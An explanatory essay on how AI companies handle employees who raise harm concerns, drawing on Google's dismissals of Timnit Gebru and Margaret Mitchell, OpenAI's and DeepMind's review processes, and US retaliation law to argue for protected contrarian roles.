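# How AI companies treat employees who raise harm concerns, and the case for protected contrarian roles

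## Internal reviewers, dissent and the ways a company can respond

Internal reviewers at artificial intelligence (AI) companies are employees whose job includes judging the harms or risks of their company's research, models or products. Some study bias or misuse on ethics teams, others test models for dangerous abilities, and others sit on committees that read research before it is published.

Internal reviewers ultimately report to managers who want to publish the paper or sell the model, and an unwelcome finding delays their work or costs them money. Between 2020 and 2026, several reviewers and safety researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere resigned or lost their jobs after raising objections. The companies and the employees mostly disagree about why. One proposed remedy is a protected contrarian role. Its holder's job is to object, and the company may not punish or remove them for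 doing so in good faith. Whether such a role would help depends on what reviewers do now, what a company can do to them, and what they could prove afterwards.

### From research paper to release

The AI laboratory DeepMind published an account of how it reviewed AlphaFold, its system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) described an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included ethicists, machine learning researchers, engineers, security experts and policy staff. They could suggest that a line of research change or slow down.

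Publication review is a company's check of staff research before anyone submits or publishes it. DeepMind's account gives little detail on how the committee read the two AlphaFold papers that went to *Nature*. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) describes this stage more closely at Google, DeepMind's sister company. Google's standard review looked for pitfalls such as disclosing trade secrets. In 2020 the company added another round for "sensitive topics", which included face analysis, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up such a topic.

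In one case a senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation software, such as the kind that chooses what a YouTube user sees next, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they need not hide the real challenges. The researchers had warned of disinformation and political polarisation in their draft. In the published version they wrote instead that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and they removed every reference to Google products.

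On DeepMind's committee an ethicist judges the company's work, whereas in Google's publication review the ethicist may be the author whose criticism is judged by lawyers and public relations staff. An employer has good reasons to check papers, so the existence of a check proves little. The changes reviewers request are better evidence, because some improve the science and others only improve the company's image. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting of research.

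When DeepMind reviewed the ethics of AlphaFold, it considered what could go wrong if anyone could use the system. It consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. From these discussions, the company concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, but that the company would need to evaluate later advances separately. This is the company's own account of a success, and it does not name anyone who argued against release. By 2024 the company had merged with a Google research team to become Google DeepMind, and it had a Responsibility and Safety Council with a similar remit. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024) describes the council as evaluating research, projects and collaborations.

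AlphaFold does one narrow thing, so DeepMind could settle most questions about misuse by asking experts in the field. A general-purpose model can do many things its makers never planned, so safety testing becomes a separate stage. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for the most serious risks, OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it is deployed, and a Critical model must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave its Astra model the first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

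A tester who reports that a model has crossed a threshold is asking colleagues to spend a great deal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Colleagues probably push back sometimes.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's top leadership makes the final decision. A tester who thinks the safeguards are too weak can put that in writing but cannot stop the release. At DeepMind, the review committee "endorsed" the AlphaFold releases, but it is unclear from that word whether the committee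 could have refused them.

These arrangements are changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training the most capable models by trial and reward). That would give internal reviewers documentation to contest months before a release date. OpenAI described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

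### Objection, disclosure and publication

A tester who believes a new model's safeguards will fail can object inside the company, disclose the concern to an outside body, or speak to the public. People who argue about dismissed researchers often conflate these acts, although each has a different audience and different risks.

An employee can object internally to a manager, to a body like the Safety Advisory Group, or through a dissent channel, a formal route for written objections that management must answer. The information stays with the company, which can still fix the fault quietly or conceal it. An employee can also disclose the concern to an outside organisation with some standing to examine it, such as a regulator or a third-party evaluator, which tests a company's models or examines its safety practices. An employee who publishes the concern makes it available to everyone and gives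 up control over what happens next.

Whether talking to an outside assessor counts as ordinary work or disclosure can depend on whether the company has approved the employee in advance. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it would work with assessors from four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, Apollo's terms require them to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and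 that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Even so, the programme seems to give unapproved employees no way to warn Apollo in confidence.

In December 2020, Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, publicly told Reuters that if the company blocked papers for reasons inconsistent with good peer review, it would be "a serious problem of censorship". Other Google staff spoke to the same reporters anonymously, which was safer for them but made their claims harder to check.

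### Exit, voice and the company's response

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people reluctant to leave, which gives voice time to work. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave. But when leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needs. AI researchers with offers from rival laboratories are in roughly that position, so Hirschman's reasoning suggests that many worried safety staff will resign without much of a fight and that objections inside the company will weaken as they go. Dismissal fits awkwardly into this scheme, because the company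 forces out someone who had chosen to stay and complain.

Hirschman's terms describe the employee's side. The company can act on the objection, answer it, ignore it, reassign or dismiss the person, or disband the team. DeepMind acted on an objection when it prepared AlphaFold's release. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues recount that the company had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but outside experts persuaded it to keep them and label them clearly. OpenAI answered the critics of its assessor programme when it kept its plan but gave them reasons that they could dispute. Overruling a reviewer in this way is not mistreatment, because reviewers are sometimes wrong and somebody has to weigh their objections against everything else the company knows.

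Ignoring an objection takes less effort than answering it, and it leaves the reviewer unable to tell whether anyone with authority has read it. Reassignment keeps the reviewer employed but moves them off the subject. Disbanding a whole team removes the function along with the critics, and the company can describe the change as a reorganisation, which may be accurate. The two sides may also disagree about whether a dismissal took place. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell, says Google fired her in December 2020, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

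### At-will employment and the steps of a retaliation claim

Private employment in the United States is "at will" by default, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or law forbids that reason. (Montana, the one exception, requires good cause after a probation period.) A company that dismisses an internal reviewer therefore has no general duty to justify the decision. The reviewer has to show that the company acted for a forbidden reason. The most relevant one here is retaliation, which means dismissing or otherwise punishing an employee for raising a concern.

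The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, explains how a retaliation claim works in its *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016). In one hypothetical case, Jane has been a saleswoman at a store for more than ten years, has excellent appraisals and has always beaten her sales quota. She gives the EEOC a witness statement supporting a colleague's sexual harassment claim. Shortly after the company learns of this, it dismisses her for failing to give 48 hours' notice of a shift swap.

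Jane's claim starts with a protected act, which here is the witness statement. Complaining about discrimination also counts if the employee believes, reasonably and in good faith, that the conduct is or could become unlawful, and complains reasonably. Such an employee is protected even if mistaken about the law. Complaints to outsiders, and even public protest, can qualify.

The next element is a punishment, known legally as a "materially adverse action". An employer's action qualifies if it would be reasonably likely to deter people from complaining. Dismissal clearly qualifies, and a transfer to harder work or exclusion from a weekly training lunch can too. A court found that a temporary move from an office to a cubicle, in line with office policy, did not. At AI companies, reassignment may therefore count as well as dismissal.

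Jane must then establish causation, which against a private employer means showing that the company would not have dismissed her "but for" a retaliatory motive. That motive need not be the only cause. The claim fails if nobody involved in the decision knew of the protected act. Close timing between the act and the dismissal helps her, but a long gap does not defeat the claim if other evidence suggests retaliation.

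At this point the employer usually gives its reason, such as poor performance, misconduct, redundancies or, in Jane's case, the late notice. Jane must show that retaliation is more likely than not; the employer does not have to disprove it. She therefore needs evidence that the stated reason is a pretext hiding the real motive. Her colleagues commonly swapped shifts with same-day notice and the store let them, which is some evidence of pretext. Other signs include an explanation that changes over time, hostile remarks by managers, and gentler treatment of people who did the same thing but had not complained. Proving the stated reason false does not by itself prove retaliation, because a company may lie to cover up something embarrassing that has nothing to do with the complaint.

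The EEOC gives a contrasting example in which an employee loses even though managers admitted being "mad" at them for filing a discrimination charge. The employee had repeatedly broken workplace safety rules, admitted it, and received a warning before filing the charge. The but-for test favours the employer when it had a sufficient independent reason for dismissal, even if managers were also angry about the complaint.

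The EEOC's guidance concerns discrimination law, so it does not cover an internal reviewer's warning that a model could help hackers. Unless another law, such as a whistleblower statute, covers the warning, the claim fails at its first step. Raising objections is also part of the reviewer's job, so a company can present its displeasure at them as a judgement on performance. The EEOC accepts that an employer may discipline someone whose protests make them ineffective in the job.

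The same steps are a fair way to assess each dispute between an AI company and its critics from 2020 to 2026, including those that no court has examined. The questions are what the person did, whether any law protected it, how the company responded, what connects the response to the person's action, what reason the company gave, and what evidence counts against that reason. The last question often has no firm answer, because the most useful evidence is how the company treated others who did the same thing, and that is usually kept in personnel files.

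### The protected contrarian role

Most internal reviewers have a duty to find fault but no special protection when they do. A protected contrarian role would combine that duty with protection. It overlaps with red teaming and whistleblowing but differs from both.

A red team is a group assigned to attack or find fault with a system, plan or argument before others do. Its members might spend weeks trying to make a model assist with a cyberattack and then hand over a list of what worked. Their assignment need not include arguing about whether the company should still release the model, and being a red team does not protect the group from being dissolved after an inconvenient result. Someone in a contrarian role would be expected to challenge the release decision itself, along with research plans and the company's reasons for them, and would keep the post after losing the argument.

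Whistleblower law protects only some disclosures of suspected wrongdoing or danger at an employer. An employee may learn whether a disclosure qualified only after being punished for it, in the dispute that follows. A contrarian would be protected from the time of appointment, before raising any objection. The protection would cover the opinion that a lawful release is unwise, which whistleblower law may well leave out. It would apply primarily to objections made inside the company, so a contrarian who took the same opinion to a newspaper would need further protection or have to rely on the law like anyone else.

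The protection covers only objections raised in good faith, and it doesn't excuse ordinary misconduct, so a contrarian who stole from the company could still lose the job. A manager tired of the objections could therefore look for a pretext to punish the contrarian. The EEOC advises employers who face a similar suspicion to have someone independently evaluate whether the proposed punishment is appropriate, and a contrarian role would need at least that safeguard.

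## Google, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, 2020–2022

Within three months Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Gebru's departure followed an argument over a paper about large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Some of the key emails are public, so readers can compare each side's later claims with what people wrote at the time.

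### The Ethical AI team

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a *Wired* article, reconstructs the history of Gebru and Mitchell's team at Google. Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and formed a small team for "ethical AI research" in late 2017. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. The team had about a dozen members and mainly did research, though Mitchell also wanted it to shape Google's products.

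The team worked mainly by persuasion. When members noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" for an engineer, one of them spoke privately with an engineer on the project, and Gmail eventually stopped suggesting gendered pronouns. Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced model cards, short documents describing where a model works well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold much less restricted services. Gebru and Mitchell also co-wrote a 2020 framework for auditing AI systems inside companies.

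Gebru had already seen an employer respond to criticism of its products. In 2018, while she was working at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published Gender Shades, a study of commercial systems, including Microsoft's, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were nearly perfect for white men and highly inaccurate for Black women. Gebru had given her managers little warning. A product manager questioned her about the study, and Microsoft's research lab then promoted a *New York Times* report about it on its homepage. Simonite notes that Microsoft kept its research division fairly isolated from the business to give researchers freedom.

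Google's managers had held up the company's first paper on fairness for months while they debated whether Google should publicly discuss discrimination by software. Gebru and Mitchell also complained repeatedly about how Google treated women and Black employees. Gebru joined the 2018 staff walkout over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and in 2019 she, Mitchell and two colleagues circulated a document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams. By 2020 Gebru and Mitchell had criticised both the company's technology and its managers, so it is hard to say which criticism led to them losing their jobs.

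In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other teams working on responsible AI attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's team. That month she asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether Bender had written anything about the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

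In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) surveyed earlier research and asked whether language models could be too big. The paper reported no new experiments. Five of its seven authors were at Google.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy used to train language models. It cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one translation model with neural architecture search, an automated search for a better model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Training a basic version of BERT, the language model Google uses in its search engine, took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. Strubell's team also estimated that gaining 0.1 points on a standard test of translation quality cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues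 argued that the people harmed by these emissions are not the people who benefit. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for their languages.

Bender and colleagues also argued that an enormous dataset taken from the web can still reflect a narrow group of people. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an earlier model, on text from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8–15% were women or girls. Cleaning the data can make this imbalance worse. One large dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which probably removed many pages by and for gay and transgender people along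 with the pornography. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that the field was misdirecting its effort. About 26% of the papers sampled from three leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited the language model BERT. Many researchers were using such models to beat tests of language understanding, but other studies had shown that the models could pass by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. The paper argued that this work took time away from methods that might lead to real understanding, and from languages with less text available.

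The paper's title comes from their last argument. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings together word patterns according to probability "without any reference to meaning". They argued that because the output is fluent, readers supply the meaning themselves and trust the text too much. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. They also warned that extremists could use GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, to fill message boards with fake supporters.

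Among other remedies, Bender and colleagues recommended the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to find the causes. This comes close to a contrarian's job. They wanted teams to do it early, before researchers became too committed to their plans to change course.

Little of this was new or shocking to specialists. OpenAI had already made the point about unrepresentative internet users in its documentation for GPT-3. An academic who saw the submitted paper told Simonite it was "middle of the road", and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring.

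Google published a detailed answer on energy a month after the paper appeared. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) drew on Google's own measurements, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, was a co-author. It found that the architecture search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the estimate of 284 by Strubell's team was 88 times too high. Strubell's team had assumed that Google ran the search on full-sized models, but Google used a much smaller stand-in task. Google's data centres were also more efficient than average, though even for an average organisation the estimate would have been 18.7 times too high. Developers can also reuse the result of a search. Google saved about 48 tonnes when it trained a chatbot with the improved design, roughly 15 times what the search had emitted.

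The correction is large, but it concerns one figure. Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the number they had just corrected and about three times the emissions of a full passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back. Google's own large models ranged from about 4 to 96 tonnes. So the paper's worst example was wrong, but its general warning about big models was reasonable for the biggest model of the time. Patterson and colleagues argued that developers could avoid most of the emissions through better designs, chips and locations. A follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), gave a possible 65-fold reduction for one widely used model design. Patterson and colleagues also wrote that Bender and Gebru "raise several legitimate issues".

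### The retraction order and its aftermath, day by day

Several senior people at Google knew about the paper early. In an October 2020 performance review that Simonite calls "glowing", Dean encouraged Gebru to work on making language software consistent with Google's AI principles. She told him about the draft, and he replied that it was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an executive on one of Google's review panels, who asked for a copy. According to Vice, Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval the next day. She and her co-authors then sent it to a conference on fairness and technology.

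In the week before Thanksgiving, Gebru got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting with Megan Kacholia, a vice president and the boss of Gebru's manager. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by Friday 27 November, the day after the holiday. Gebru recalls that Kacholia described the objections only vaguely and attributed them to product leaders and others inside the company.

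On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a document listing the paper's supposed faults. Kacholia had told him not to send it to her. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document contained no specific edits. The unnamed critics complained that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had "engineered" all its uses of language models to avoid the problems described. That Friday, Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply in which she asked how she could revise the paper.

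Gebru left on a planned road trip on Saturday 28 November. On Monday, Kacholia emailed to ask for confirmation that the paper would either be withdrawn from the conference or have the Google employees' names removed. Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December.

In the one to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert* quotes a letter from her team that lists slightly different conditions: openness about who had called for the retraction, a series of meetings with the Ethical AI team, and an explanation of what research Google would accept.

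The other email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI laboratory that housed her team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced it in full. Gebru was responding to colleagues writing a report about the low share of women among the organisation's hires that year, about 14%. She told them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", since nobody held leaders accountable. She described the order to retract her paper as "silencing marginalized voices", and urged her colleagues to look for ways to put outside pressure on Google, such as through Congress.

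On the evening of 2 December, Gebru learned from a member of her team that she had apparently resigned. Kacholia had sent an email to Gebru's personal account rejecting her conditions and saying that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". Kacholia's stated reason was that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's work account, and she said on Twitter that the company had fired her.

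Dean sent staff his account on Thursday 3 December. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. A team from several departments then decided that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Dean said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research on efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent work to reduce it. He also said Gebru had demanded the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, as well as their exact feedback, and had threatened to leave if she did not get them. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," he wrote.

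### Late notice and missing research

Dean was right that the paper reached reviewers only a day before the deadline, but figures that Google employees published from the company's internal review system suggest this was common. According to the staff letter Vice cites, most approvals came right before a paper's deadline, and 41% came after it. The two-week rule seems to have resembled the shop rule about shift swaps in the EEOC's hypothetical case, which the store enforced against Jane but not her colleagues. Gebru's supporters compiled the figures, which don't show whether reviewers were usually stricter about late papers that involved Google's main products.

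Dean also wrote that the paper "was approved for submission", without saying who approved it. *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), identifies Bengio as the manager who gave approval. If so, Gebru's own manager had approved the paper, and Google withdrew that approval about six weeks later. Gebru wrote that she had warned the public relations and policy staff before starting the paper and had waited two months for their comments. Still, Google could reasonably want a second look at a paper that carried its name and criticised technology in its search engine. In a version of his email quoted by The Jakarta Post (2020), Dean wrote that the gaps "prevented us from being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it".

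It is harder to judge whether the paper ignored relevant work, because the authors revised it before publication. The final text covers methods for shrinking models, tools for measuring energy use and the case for judging models by their efficiency. It still repeats the mistaken figure of 284 tonnes, though an outsider could hardly have spotted the error in December 2020. Patterson and colleagues explained it four months later and acknowledged that the earlier publications had not made the use of a small stand-in task obvious. The complaint about bias is stronger, at least against the published version. The paper mainly cites studies that detect bias. It recommends choosing and documenting data carefully, and contains little on techniques for correcting a trained model.

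Authors normally fix such faults by revising. Someone at Google could have told Gebru about the stand-in task, which would have improved the paper. Instead Kacholia set a deadline that, according to Gebru, was unrelated to the conference's timetable, and withheld the written criticism. Google later told Simonite that managers feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company. Dean described the review as part of "our regular process", but it is unusual to receive comments on a paper by having a confidential document read aloud. Other Google researchers told Simonite that they could usually work through managers' objections. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

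Google had a commercial motive to suppress the paper. Its search business brought in $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020, and one employee with experience of research review told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". This makes censorship plausible but doesn't prove it. Simonite could not find out who decided to block the paper or why, and some employees suspected a turf war with other responsible AI teams that had closer ties to Google's products.

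### Resignation or dismissal

Google and Gebru disagree less about her email to Kacholia than their public statements suggest. Neither side published the email, but both agree that she set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving. Gebru told the press that she would plan to resign after a transition period if there was no further discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). Dean likewise wrote in his memo that she would "work on an end date". She wrote on Twitter, in a post that Information Age quotes, "I hadn't resigned – I had asked for simple conditions first". She expected to discuss the matter after her holiday.

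"Dismissal" is a better word than "resignation" for what happened on 2 December. Gebru had offered to leave at some later date if talks failed, which gave Google an opportunity to end her employment, but Google chose to end it that same day. Bengio, her manager, did not know of any resignation. Vice reports that under California law, a worker who announces a future leaving date counts as fired if the employer ends the job immediately. Gebru had not even named a date. No court ruled on the question.

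In addition to resignation, Kacholia cited Gebru's email to the mailing list as misconduct by a manager. Google had some grounds for annoyance, because Gebru had told a large group of colleagues that their diversity work was pointless and encouraged them to seek outside pressure on their employer. Dean complained that she had told hundreds of people "to stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That summary is unfair, because she told them to stop writing documents and make leaders accountable instead, which is a disagreement about how to improve diversity. Google later announced that it would consider progress on diversity when assessing top executives, which was close to what she had asked for.

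### The case as a retaliation claim

A claim based on the paper would probably have failed at the first step, showing a protected act, because discrimination law does not cover a researcher who objects when her employer blocks an article on energy use and training data. Gebru's email to the mailing list was much closer to a protected act, because in it she complained about the hiring of women and linked her own treatment to being one of the "people like me who are constantly dehumanized". Google would have argued that the email was too general to be protected, or too disruptive coming from a manager.

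The punishment was Gebru's dismissal, which came one day after her email. The people who decided to dismiss her knew about the email, and Kacholia gave it as a reason for ending her employment early, so a lawyer would have had unusually direct evidence of a link. There was also some evidence of pretext, including Dean's praise in October, his inaccurate description of her email, and Google's tolerance of late approvals in other cases.

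Google's best defence is that Gebru would have left anyway. The company was free to refuse her conditions, and by her own account she would then have left after a transition. If so, the email changed only the date of her departure, which could have defeated much of her claim under the but-for test. She could have answered that managers often negotiate after an ultimatum, and that she had asked for that conversation. Google might also have cited her conduct over a longer period. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided certain technical topics because they feared arguments about race and gender. But those arguments were partly complaints about racism and sexism at work, so Google would have struggled to separate her manner from the complaints that the law protects.

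Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, reported that on the day Gebru left, the US labour board accused Google of illegal dismissals. The accusation gave her supporters another reason to suspect retaliation, but it would have helped her little in law. The board enforces employees' right to act together over working conditions. That right generally does not extend to supervisors, and Gebru was a manager.

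On the public evidence, Gebru had an arguable legal claim over her complaint about discrimination and a weak one over the paper. The law gave the least protection to the work Google had hired her to do, which was finding problems with AI.

### The petition and the "sensitive topics" rules

More than 1,400 Google employees had signed a petition supporting Gebru by 4 December, when MIT Technology Review (2020) reported on the dispute. A few days later Vice counted 2,040 signatures from employees and 2,658 from people outside the company. AIWI puts the final total at about 7,000, including about 2,700 Google employees. The signatories wanted Google to explain why senior managers had blocked the paper and to set clear rules for reviewing research. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) described outside academics who stopped providing the unpaid reviews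 on which Google, the largest contributor to AI conferences, depended.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent a memo to staff the following week. He apologised for the circumstances of Gebru's departure, accepted responsibility for restoring employees' trust and promised a review of what had happened. He did not concede that Google had dismissed her or treated the paper wrongly, and Gebru called it a non-apology.

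On 16 December Gebru's team sent Pichai a letter asking for an apology, her reinstatement and the removal of Kacholia from their chain of command. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, according to Fortune (2020). *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, in the newsletter alphabetworkers, quotes their central demand, that ethics researchers should be free to challenge Google's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas". This is close to a request for a protected contrarian role for a whole team. The next day nine members of Congress wrote to Pichai about bias in language models, corporate influence over research and Google's lack of diversity, and asked for the company's current policy on reviewing papers.

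On 23 December, Reuters revealed part of that policy, the extra round of review for "sensitive topics". Besides the oil industry and bias in Google's own services, the topics included China, Israel, religion and location data, according to The Verge Today (2020). Google had introduced the review earlier that year, so it was not a reaction to Gebru. Other researchers had also faced pressure to make their papers more positive, which makes her experience look less like an isolated lapse.

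After Gebru left, Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in a long internal email that company lawyers had changed a different paper on large language models. He said the changes played down the problems he and his co-authors had found and removed mentions of Google's technology. He compared the intervention to "Big Brother stepping in". Carlini was not known for campaigning about diversity at Google or for threatening to resign, which suggests that the company's sensitivity about language models did not depend on how Gebru had behaved.

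### Mitchell's dismissal and the changes Google announced

Mitchell believed that the sexism and racism she saw at Google had contributed to Gebru's dismissal. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on alleged discrimination. Google announced on 20 January 2021 that the search had triggered a security system and that the company had suspended her. She had publicly warned about censorship at Google a month earlier.

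Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. It said it had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential, business-sensitive documents. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after "raising concerns of race and gender equity". According to AIWI, Mitchell said she was looking for files related to Gebru's dismissal.

Google had a stronger case against Mitchell than against Gebru. Mitchell had complained about discrimination, which is a protected act, but the company could point to a specific breach of its rules that she did not wholly deny. A reason of that kind was enough in the EEOC's example of the employee who repeatedly broke safety rules, even though managers were also angry. Her claim would have depended on facts that are not public, including whether the documents were mainly her own notes or contained business secrets,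 and whether Google dismissed other employees who had copied files in bulk. An employee who suspects discrimination may need to save the evidence before losing access to it, as Gebru lost hers overnight. But saving it may break security rules and give the employer an independent reason for dismissal.

On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced the results of its review of Gebru's departure. Dean apologised that the company had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity", but Google did not reinstate Gebru. In addition to the new diversity measure for executives, it changed its procedures for sensitive research and for employees' departures. It put Croak, the executive who had asked to read the paper, in charge of a new centre that combined the Ethical AI team with its other responsible AI groups.

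Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. Earlier advice could prevent another last-minute retraction, which would help authors. It also gives the people whose products are being criticised a say at the start of the research, when an author has no finished paper to defend. The team had asked for the right to contest Google's commercial interests, but Google did not adopt it.

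Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support Google's argument that it could police itself. The events of that winter damaged that argument instead. Organisers of the conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, a University of Western Ontario researcher who studies how AI affects society, refused $60,000 in Google funding. He had applied for it in December 2020, when he still regarded the Ethical AI team as a "strong example" of what corporate researchers could do. In April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. They also called on companies to set up whistleblowing channels inside their laboratories.

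### After Google

Bengio left in 2021 after 14 years and joined Apple. His exit mattered particularly because Gebru and Mitchell had regarded him as an ally and he had stood between them and more senior managers. David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned publicly over the company's treatment of Gebru. These departures fit the pattern Hirschman described, in which people with good alternatives leave and take their influence with them.

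The dispute brought the paper far more readers than it would otherwise have had. The paper appeared in March 2021 under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thin disguise for Mitchell, and the acknowledgements stated that an employer had required some authors to remove their names. *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk by Bender (2022), restored all the missing names, crediting Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson alongside the others. "Stochastic parrot" has since become a common term of criticism for language models. Google gained little by keeping its name off the paper. It also did not slow down, announcing in May 2021 that large language models would play a more central part in its search engine and voice assistant.

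Gebru concluded that critical research needed institutions outside the industry. Before she joined Google, a friend had warned her that the company was harmful to women and impossible to change, and she had argued that she could nudge it in a better direction. By June 2021 she conceded the point to Simonite and said she could not imagine working in the industry again soon. She was then raising money for an independent institute because she wanted researchers to have choices other than being "paid by the DOD [US Department of Defense] or by Google".

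Gebru later founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms of AI and the influence of large technology companies over its development. AIWI reports that DAIR received more than $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. None of these funders sells language models, so DAIR's researchers can publish criticism without a product team's approval. But outside institutes rarely have the computing power or data of a company like Google, and their researchers cannot raise concerns informally with the engineers building a product such as Gmail.

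Dean, who had signed the memo and become the public face of the decision, admitted to CNET in May 2021 that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. In August 2026, Pichai announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Dean was leaving after 27 years and that Google was "excited to support him". According to Fortune (2026), Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor.

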